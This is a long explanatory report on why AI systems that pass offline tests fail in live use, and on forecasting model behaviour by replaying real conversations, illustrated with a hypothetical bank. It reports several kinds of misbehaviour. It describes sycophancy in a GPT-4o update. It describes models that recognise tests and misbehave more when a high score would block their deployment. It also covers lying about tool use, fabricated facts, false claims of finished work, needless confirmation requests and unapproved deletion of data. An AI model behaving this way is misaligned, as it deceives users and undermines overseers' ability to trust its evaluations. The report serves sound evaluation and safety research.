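### Do better scores lead to better business results?

*A/B Agent* (2026) compares offline scores with the results of live experiments. Its system proposes strategies for companies to try in A/B tests, and a separate language model scores them on qualities such as correctness, feasibility and strength of evidence. The overall score had a correlation of 0.668 with online results, so it accounted for about 45% of the variation in them. The score for correctness alone had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.742. Given one strategy that helped and one that did harm, the helpful one would have the higher overall score about 87% of the time.

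These figures are encouraging, and they compare the model's grades with live performance rather than with another test. But the model was grading proposals, not the behaviour of an AI product. The nearest equivalent at the bank would be an expert who reads a proposed change to the card agent's prompt and predicts whether customers will benefit. Companies also have little reason to publish scores that predicted nothing, so published correlations are probably stronger than typical ones.

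*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) argues that what matters for release decisions is whether a change in the test score predicts the change in the live result when a team edits a prompt or replaces a model. A score can track good outcomes from one conversation to the next without predicting the effect of such changes. The paper draws a comparison with medicine, where a biomarker may be linked to survival across patients even though a drug that improves the biomarker doesn't help them live longer.

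Something similar could happen to the card agent. Conversations with high marks for clear explanation might also have the happiest customers, because simple requests are easy to explain and resolve. If the bank then told the agent to explain more, the marks would rise, but customers who wanted a stolen card blocked at once might be less happy.

The paper proposes a gate that would release a change, drop it or send it to an A/B test. To set it up, the bank would collect past changes with both offline and live results, and estimate how much live improvement usually follows from a given offline improvement. Changes with a clearly good or bad forecast could skip the live trial, and the rest would go to a small share of customers first.

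The past changes must be comparable with the new one. Data from twenty prompt edits may be of little use in predicting what will happen when the bank replaces the language model. Random error in the test scores also makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If the true offline improvements have a standard deviation of 2 points and the error in measuring them is just as large, a simple fitted line will have half the correct slope on average. Errors by the LLM judge can distort the estimate further.

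Few companies have enough past experiments with AI products to do this well. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) cites a 2023 study at Netflix that evaluated a surrogate measure on 200 A/B tests. The bank can start by recording a forecast and a live result for every release, using the same criteria for both. It should still separately judge rare, serious failures, such as sending a card to a thief.

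## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in use?

Suppose the card agent passes 96% of its test cases, but a review of live conversations a month after release finds that it handled only 88% of them properly. This difference between offline test results and live performance is called the production gap. A forecast recorded before release lets the bank measure the gap but not explain it. The gap can have several causes, which require different checks.

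### Requirements nobody tested

A thief steals a bag containing a customer's card and phone, and the customer contacts the bank from a laptop. The card agent verifies the customer's identity, blocks the card, orders a replacement to the address on file and explains when it will arrive. Then it texts a confirmation to the stolen phone. Call-centre staff would probably have known not to do this, but nobody at the bank wrote it down as a rule, so the attempt passes every check.

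More test cases with the same criteria would miss this too. Before release, the bank can instead show transcripts of conversations that passed to people who do the job and ask what they would object to. Criteria written without looking at real output can be a poor guide. *Case Study* (Husain, 2026) describes a lesson planner for the Brazilian education non-profit Nova Escola, whose developer wrote a rubric before studying the planner's errors. The planner never failed most of the criteria, so the team labelled data it didn't need.

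An organisation may also write a requirement down and never test it, which is what happened at OpenAI in 2025.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company had already run safety tests and offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Internal experts had tried the model, and a small number of users had received it in an A/B test. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results.

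The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt three days after the release began and started a full rollback the next day.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk, but no pre-release evaluation measured it. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and people may prefer replies that flatter them. OpenAI had also just added thumbs ratings to its training signals, so the model was likely to do well in a test that counted them. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

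Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing.

The case also shows that a live trial can miss a problem it doesn't measure. Customers might rate the card agent higher if it skipped the tedious identity questions.

### Users who ask different things

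People who write test questions tend to write complete ones. One question in the contract assistant's golden set is how much notice the bank must give to end the cleaning contract. An employee might instead type "can we still get out of the cleaning thing", which the assistant can't answer without also knowing today's date and the renewal date.

Users also change what they ask once they have seen the replies. If the assistant handles simple questions well, employees may start asking which of its 300 contracts the bank could leave before June. Suppose the assistant is right on 92% of questions about one contract and 60% of questions about several. If one golden-set question in ten involves several contracts, the overall score is about 89%. If the share grows to four in ten in live use, accuracy falls to about 79%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. OpenAI noticed this kind of shift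 in ChatGPT, which people were using for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

To catch this, the bank can sort a random sample of each month's live questions by type and compare the mix with the golden set. It can then reweight the test results to match live use and write cases for any type the golden set lacks.

### Conditions the test environment leaves out

Test environments are usually tidier than production. For example, if a harness searches a company's contract archive through an administrator's account, the assistant being tested can read every document. In production, an employee may have permission to open the cleaning contract but not the amendment that changed its notice period. The assistant then gives the old notice period, and the employee has no way of knowing that a document is missing. Running the same test cases through ordinary employees' accounts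 would expose the problem.

The card agent's test database has one active card for each customer. A real customer may have ordered a replacement in the bank's app ten minutes before starting the chat, and the agent may then order a second one. The bank should include untidy records like this in its tests and make some tools respond slowly or fail halfway through. It can also restart the agent mid-conversation. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines how routine restarts, replacements and shutdowns can break agents that otherwise run correctly.

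Slow tools are dangerous because an agent may repeat a request that has already gone through. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe how the digital bank Nubank designs every tool that takes an action so that repeating a call has no further effect. In a live A/B test of an agent that explains the bank's products, customer satisfaction rose, but the share of customers who solved their problem without a human fell by 1.5 points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures in requests to the language model.

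Tests can also repeat a developer's mistake. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) recounts 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and runs. In one, a function looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it somewhere else. The tests passed because they put the file where the code expected it. The function ran in a reduced mode for five days before anyone noticed.

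*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 failures reported by users of open-source models, traces the main reliability problems to environments, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. A bank that rents a model over the internet avoids much of the work of setting up and running it, but depends on the supplier to do that work properly.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

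In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's replies worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

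Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases changes to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

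At first the misrouting affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, too few to change an average score much. If a model normally passes 94% of cases and misrouted requests pass half the time, the average falls by about 0.35 points, well within the 1.5-point margin of error of a test with 1,000 independent cases. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. On the same assumptions, that would lower the average by seven points.

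The problem also affected users unevenly, which the average does not show. After one message went to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some people had one bad reply after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations, which slowed the investigation.

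Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Catching the misrouting required tests in production, because even an excellent question won't reveal the fault if it goes to a correctly configured server. The bank could do something similar by sending a fixed set of contract questions through the live assistant every day.

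### Errors that build up over a conversation

A cooperative simulated customer may finish in five turns, while a real one may need thirty because they misremember which card is missing, go off to look for it and come back with another question. If each turn has a 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake, about 95% of five-turn conversations will have none, but only about 74% of thirty-turn conversations will.

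This calculation treats mistakes as independent, but in practice one often leads to the next. If the agent mistakes the customer's lost credit card for a debit card at turn four, it may carry out every later step correctly but for the wrong card.

Other problems are visible only across several turns. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that users were becoming unhappy. In one conversation, the assistant asked for permission to continue in eight consecutive turns instead of taking the obvious next step. A scorer that grades each reply separately would probably have passed all eight.

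The bank can report pass rates by conversation length and add long cases with corrections, interruptions and changes of subject. It can also start a test halfway through a conversation, with a mistake already in the transcript, and check whether the agent detects it.

### Changes after validation

A test result applies to the version that the harness ran, but after release a supplier may update the model or a colleague may edit a shared prompt. Even a stronger model can break a product that worked only because the old model filled gaps in its instructions. For example, Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, and Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 looked up the customer's details before replying even when its instructions did not tell it to, but GPT-5 needed an explicit instruction. With that instruction added, the GPT-5 version did better with live customers and on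 every automated evaluator except the one for conciseness.

The contract assistant's search also depends on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage or question. If the bank switches to a new embedding model for questions without rebuilding its index of contracts, the search may stop finding the right passages. Panellists at a webinar covered in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) named drift in embeddings as a source of significant errors.

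The bank can compare the live configuration with the run record each day and rerun the suite when they differ. If a supplier doesn't announce updates, a small daily test may reveal them.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code again got worse for some users in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Tests before release | What users met | Outcome |
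|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | Slightly lower quality, much faster replies | The agent seemed less intelligent | Reversed on 7 April |
| 26 March: clear old reasoning once when a user returns after more than an hour | Passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff | A bug cleared it on every later turn, making the agent forgetful and repetitive | Fixed on 10 April |
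| 16 April: instructions to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 | No decline in several weeks of testing | Worse code | Reversed on 20 April |

The tests did detect the drawback of the first change, and the mistake was misjudging how much users would mind it. The second change introduced an error that built up as the agent kept working and gradually lost the reasons for its earlier choices. The bug appeared only after a long pause. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce the bug, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

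After the complaints about the third change, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, but the drop is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared in both models.

The three changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of tests for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, to release risky changes gradually and to have more staff use the public version. Because Anthropic develops both the model and the product, it could investigate parts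 of the system that a company renting a model would not normally see, so the bank would probably have taken longer to find the problem.

### A suite that stops tracking quality

Suppose the card agent fails a test with a customer staying at a hotel. The team adds a sentence about hotels to the prompt, and the case passes. After thirty rounds of such fixes, the agent handles the suite's 200 customers very well but may be no better with a customer staying at a friend's house. The score no longer measures the agent's quality, even though the team made every fix in good faith.

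A second set of cases that the team never sees would expose this. If the pass rate rises from 88% to 97% on the known cases but only from 87% to 89% on the hidden ones, most of the gain is specific to the known cases. The bank needs to replace the hidden cases occasionally, because every decision based on their results gives the team some information about them.

Hidden test cases can't show whether the criteria still match what customers need. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* proposes a gate that lets changes with large test gains skip the live trial, and points out that this can hide the problem. Large test gains could stop producing better results for customers without the remaining trials showing it. The paper recommends sending a random share of these changes to a live trial anyway.

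### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is when a model detects that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test measures behaviour that real users won't encounter. The card agent's tests might use customer names like "Test Customer 14" and an identity service that always answers instantly. A model that detected these signs might apply the identity rules more strictly than usual, or less strictly because no real person could lose money.

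In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI examined the written reasoning of o3, a 2025 model, at several stages of its training. Some samples came from alignment tests, scenarios that check whether a model will deceive people or break rules. The share of these samples in which o3 remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training to improve its capabilities, although that training included no alignment tests. On tests of difficult engineering work, the share stayed at zero.

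OpenAI also measured a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test but was rare in live use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with the coding agent Codex and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two samples came from different models, so the rates are not comparable.

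According to OpenAI, awareness of being in an alignment test influenced how often o3 misbehaved, though the relationship is complicated. In one scenario, the model found out that a high score would prevent its deployment. Between the end of capability training and release, metagaming in that scenario rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or to leave its thoughts about tests out of its written reasoning.

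These findings apply only partly to routine business tasks. Alignment scenarios often contain an obvious temptation or a threat to the model, which a question about a notice period does not. In the deployment scenario, signs of evaluation awareness increased only when a high score would count against the model. There were no such signs in the engineering tests, which also suggests that ordinary work seldom makes a model think it is being tested. But those tests did not involve customers, and a test in which an impostor asks for a card resembles a check on whether the model will break a rule. The measurements also count only what a model writes down, so they may understate awareness.

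The bank could run its impostor cases in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic names, account histories and delays. A difference in the pass rates would show that these signs affect the agent. If the rates were the same, the agent might still have recognised both versions as tests, because the realistic one could contain clues that the bank's staff had overlooked.

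### Tracing a live failure to its cause

Several of these mechanisms can produce the same symptom. Suppose a monitoring check flags a conversation in which the card agent promised a new card, because it can find no order for one. *CARE* (2026), which describes a food-delivery company's customer-service agent, sorts confirmed failures into five groups of causes. Applied to the missing card, they might look like this:

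| Cause | What might have happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent ignored a clear instruction to place the order first | Retrain or replace the model, or enforce the order of steps in code |
| Policy or prompt | The instructions allowed a promise before the order | Rewrite the instructions |
| Tool or routing | The order tool reported success for a rejected order | Fix the tool |
| Judge or inspection | The order existed, but the check looked in the wrong place | Correct the check and discard the flag |
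| Infrastructure | The database timed out while saving the order | Restore the service and place the order again |

To separate these causes, the company replays the conversation where it can, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. It should run each version several times, as with test cases. If the promise disappears when only the instructions change, the old instructions were probably at fault. If the company can't isolate a cause, it keeps the label "unknown". If the first error came from a tool, the company repairs the tool even when the model made mistakes later, because the model was then working from false information.

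### Which failures a better suite could have caught

Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the automated checks in place before each one could have fully prevented none of them and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of the kind of check that was missing. The checks Wu later added would block at least part of the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

The zero is partly a result of how Wu chose the incidents, because each one included a period when the system was failing and every automated check still passed. The incidents also come from one person's assistant, and the checks were mostly conventional software tests. Still, the audit suggests that a test suite is much better at preventing a repeat of a failure than at preventing the first occurrence. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures.

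A failure that a test suite missed may still have been foreseeable. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, and its expert testers had doubts, so it could easily have tested for sycophancy. Anthropic found the harm from the word limits within days of the release by running broader evaluations, which it could have run before the release. The bug that cleared old reasoning was harder to catch, because the test would have needed a pause of over an hour, several more turns and the same version of the product that customers had. At the bank, call-centre staff could have spotted the message to the stolen phone by reading a few transcripts.

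The misrouted requests are different because they depended on how live traffic moved between real servers. Even a better offline suite would have missed them, though repeated tests on the production system could have found them. Other mistakes become apparent only when a user acts on a reply. In one conversation Sheahan describes, a user ambiguously asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, and the user discovered the misunderstanding only after running it and losing the data. A suite can now include ambiguous deletion requests, but someone first has to realise that they matter.

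Changes in how people use a system are harder still to test in advance. After three months of good answers, employees may stop opening the clauses that the contract assistant cites. Its accuracy could remain at 85% while missed deadlines rise, because employees catch fewer of its errors. The bank could detect this by logging how often employees open the cited clause and asking those who missed a deadline what they had checked.

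## Can replaying real conversations forecast a new model's behaviour?

Test suites contain only the situations that someone thought of, but a company with a live product also has a record of what its users asked. Before the bank moves the card agent to a new language model, it could replay last month's conversations to see how the new model would have replied. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on several of ChatGPT's models by comparing its forecasts with what the models did in live use.

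### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose a customer tells the card agent that a card is missing, the agent asks which one, and the customer answers "the blue one". The simulation keeps the conversation up to that answer, removes everything after it and has the new model write the next reply. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each one with everything that came before it.
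2. Generate the next reply with the new model, in conditions as close to live use as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions that an LLM judge will follow for each kind of misbehaviour, and record how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judges on the new model's live conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

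Because the sample is random, a behaviour found in 0.2% of simulated replies should appear in roughly 0.2% of live ones. Tests made of hard cases can't provide this estimate. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for instance, come from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent average use.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when OpenAI deployed GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The judges looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

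The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before the team looked at the live results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts. The team could not have adjusted them to fit the results, but they don't quite meet the standard of a forecast made before release.

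### Which way the rates moved

A team deciding whether to release a model will first want to know which problems will get worse. When a behaviour's live rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the nine of 20 categories that also had a set of challenging prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts.

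The simulation's 92% is 12 correct predictions out of 13, and the challenging prompts' 54% is 7 out of 13. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they drew no unsafe replies from any version and so predicted no change. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. When small changes are included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the prompts on 16. The simulation did better in all three comparisons, but with so few cases, its true advantage could be much smaller than the percentages suggest.

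The forecast rates also followed the live ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of absolute differences. A high correlation is easier to reach here than it looks, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times more common than others whichever model is in use. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the GPT-5.2 rates. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, so for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, about half the forecasts would fall between 7 and 15.

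### The forecast of no change

Williams and colleagues had expected the simulation to beat a forecast of no change, and for GPT-5.4 it didn't. They had chosen a score in advance that measures how surprising the live counts would be if the forecast were true. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was no better, because some of its misses were large. These six categories show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

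| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to have finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do sums but behaves as if it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automatic audit, run retrospectively, would have caught it before that release. However, for GPT-5.4 the simulation underestimated its rate 21-fold.

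The simulation came closer to the live rate than the no-change forecast did in eight of the 11 categories where that rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The first result makes the simulation look better than it is, because a no-change forecast is always off by at least 1.5-fold in those categories. A team also can't know before release which categories will fall into which group.

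The team can see where the forecast differs from the current live rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. Five of the live rates then moved in the forecast direction. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, rose although they were forecast to fall, which is a more dangerous error than forecasting a rise that doesn't happen.

The simulation's rates came closer to the live rates than those from the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories. This result passes the usual test of significance, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing the live data. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the team of favouring its own method.

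### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation runs the model differently from the live service, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these two errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then simulated it again on its own live conversations. Any remaining difference from the live rate had to come from how the simulation ran the model. The difference between this simulation and the earlier one showed the effect of using older conversations.

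The bank could do the same calculation. Suppose a new contract assistant gives unsupported answers in 1% of replies when the bank replays the old version's conversations, 2% when it replays the new version's own conversations, and 6% in live use. Using the older conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of two, and the simulated environment made it too low by a further factor of three, so the live rate was six times the forecast. The two errors can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

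In the study, the environment caused most of the largest forecast errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects the main fault was generating replies through different software from the live service, which it has since changed. If that is right, a company can work on the worst errors through engineering, though it has little control over what its users will ask next.

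A company can also reduce environment error by simulating both the old and the new model and comparing the results, as long as the environment distorts both in the same way. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for the new model, so the comparison predicted almost no change, which was nearly right. Comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 would have wrongly suggested a fall of a third. OpenAI simulated both models in this way for a later release, GPT-5.6 Sol.

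The final step, comparing the forecast with live results, has proved hard to keep up. In the same safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI explains that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. The bank should therefore keep a working copy of the old simulation until it has made the comparison.

Conversation error also matters, and using recent conversations may reduce it. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt could explain part of this variation, but replaying last month's conversations still seems safer than replaying last year's.

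### Whether the model notices

Replay should also reduce evaluation awareness, because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were typical signs of a test.

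The model's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. Thoughts about graders or monitoring appeared in 0.12% of live conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of conventional test runs, depending on the test. On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

Later evidence is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of coding work in which 9.6% of Astra's attempts showed awareness of a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original live traffic. Several older models had produced the live traffic, so part of the increase may reflect Astra's own tendency to think about tests. The simulation also had to imitate the model's tools, which gave the model more chances to notice something odd.

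### When the model uses tools

A chat model's reply can be replayed from text alone, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding conversations from OpenAI staff. They gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge wrongly picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all the added resources, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. In later tests with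 a newer judge, the error rate was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra.

A convincing simulation could still give the wrong rates, so the team also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic. The simulated rates were similar to the live ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted an increase in seriously unwanted actions over GPT-5.5, and monitoring of OpenAI's staff found an increase of similar size. Some of the replayed conversations came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably made that forecast easier.

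To assess Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and counted actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. At the same rates, a firm with 5,000 tasks would expect about three flags for Astra and seven for Sol, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

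### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's logs, and a company launching its first AI product has no logs of its own. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

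*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Forecasts this imprecise can separate common problems from rare ones but can't support a release gate with a fixed threshold.

WildChat was least accurate for forecasting behaviour connected with tools and long tasks. Errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the study's average error of 3.6-fold across all kinds of misalignment, so it probably reflects a few very large errors. It is still plausible that errors were larger in these categories, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

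Sheahan and Carroll also hid the models' written reasoning from the judge, since most companies can't see it. The average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A bank that rents its model could therefore still use a judge that sees only replies and tool calls, but that judge would be less reliable at detecting concealed uncertainty.

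### How much carries over to the bank

The main study left out almost everything that resembles the bank's products. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' software, the coding agent Codex and every conversation with an attached file. Its judges looked for general misbehaviour, whereas the bank needs to know whether a notice period is correct. All the evidence comes from OpenAI forecasting its own models' behaviour, and nobody has published a comparable test on a business product.

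The contract assistant is the easier of the two to replay, since most of its conversations are one question and one answer. The bank would have to restore the archive and the employee's access rights as they were on the day of the conversation, and set the date to match. It would also need the right answer from a lawyer or a trusted record, because the old assistant's reply may have been wrong.

Scoring a single reply misses more with the card agent. If the old agent checked the customer's identity in its second message and the bank replays the conversation from the fifth, the replay doesn't test whether the new agent would make that check. Replaying from the customer's first message would test that, but it wouldn't show what the customer would have said next. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI saw no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but those experiments were on ChatGPT, where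 a reply rarely triggers an irreversible step such as posting a card.

The bank could reuse recorded results from the agent's tools on a modest scale. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives a new model the exact tool outputs from a real investigation, then compares its conclusions with the old model's across 50 cases. This requires no live calls, but it fails when the new model requests something the old one never looked up. The bank would then have to invent responses, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) acknowledges that its own simulated tools leave delays, stored data and side effects untested.

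### What 20,000 conversations can reveal

OpenAI puts the lower limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. Most firms have far fewer conversations to work with. Suppose the bank has 20,000, replays one reply from each and has a judge that makes no mistakes:

| True rate of a failure | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | Almost 100% |
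| 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

If the bank finds no cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred more often than that, so at those rates each of the 12 would very probably appear at least once.

One appearance is enough only if the bank already has a judge that checks for that failure. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would need ten examples to discover an unknown kind. They calculated that a behaviour must be common enough to produce about 20 cases on average for ten to be almost certain, allowing for up to ten new kinds at once. That is a rate of about 0.003% in their 700,000 conversations, but 0.1%, or one reply in 1,000, in the bank's 20,000. Only five of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour were that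 common. The calculation also assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten examples, and calculator hacking is so far the only real evidence for that.

A change in how often a model fails is harder to detect than the failure itself. If the old model makes a certain mistake in 0.2% of replies and the new one in 0.3%, the bank would expect 40 and 60 cases respectively. The standard error of that difference is about ten, so the bank would detect the 50% increase only about half the time. Comparing the models' replies conversation by conversation would help somewhat if both models tended to fail on the same ones.

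The judge's mistakes matter more at these low rates. A judge that wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 would raise about 20 false alarms, as many as the real cases of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies. But a person can read 40 flagged replies in an afternoon.

Replay is weakest on impersonation, the bank's worst case. If one conversation in 100 involved an impostor, the logs would contain about 200 attempts, but the bank may not know which they were. Even if it could identify them all and the new agent resisted every one, the upper limit on successful impersonation would still be 1.5% of attempts. The bank therefore still needs the impostor cases it wrote itself, and can use replay to find everyday problems that nobody thought to write cases for.

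### Privacy and consent

OpenAI used only conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models, and it left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats. Software removed account details and other identifying information before the analysis, and the researchers published only totals and rates. WildChat contains conversations from people who explicitly agreed to have them collected and published in return for free access to a chatbot.

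A customer who reports a lost card has not necessarily agreed to anything similar. Before replaying a conversation, the bank has to confirm that its terms and the law allow it to use customer messages for testing. If another company runs the new model, the bank also has to settle whether that company may receive the messages, how long it may keep them and whether it may train on them. For the contract assistant, supplier agreements may also forbid the bank to share their text.

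Blanking out names and addresses could spoil the test. If the customer's address has to match the one on file, the bank should replace both with the same invented address. Realistic replacements also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested than blanks would. Some customers could still be recognised from their stories, so the bank should limit who can read the transcripts and delete the copies once it has checked the forecast.

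Asking for consent can also make the forecast less representative. Customers who have just lost money to a thief may be less willing than others to let the bank reuse their messages, so the replay may contain too few of the conversations that matter most. The bank can check for this by comparing the share of stolen-card reports in the replay with the share in all its service records, and can give the under-represented conversations more weight.

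## What do simulated customers, live trials and monitoring add?

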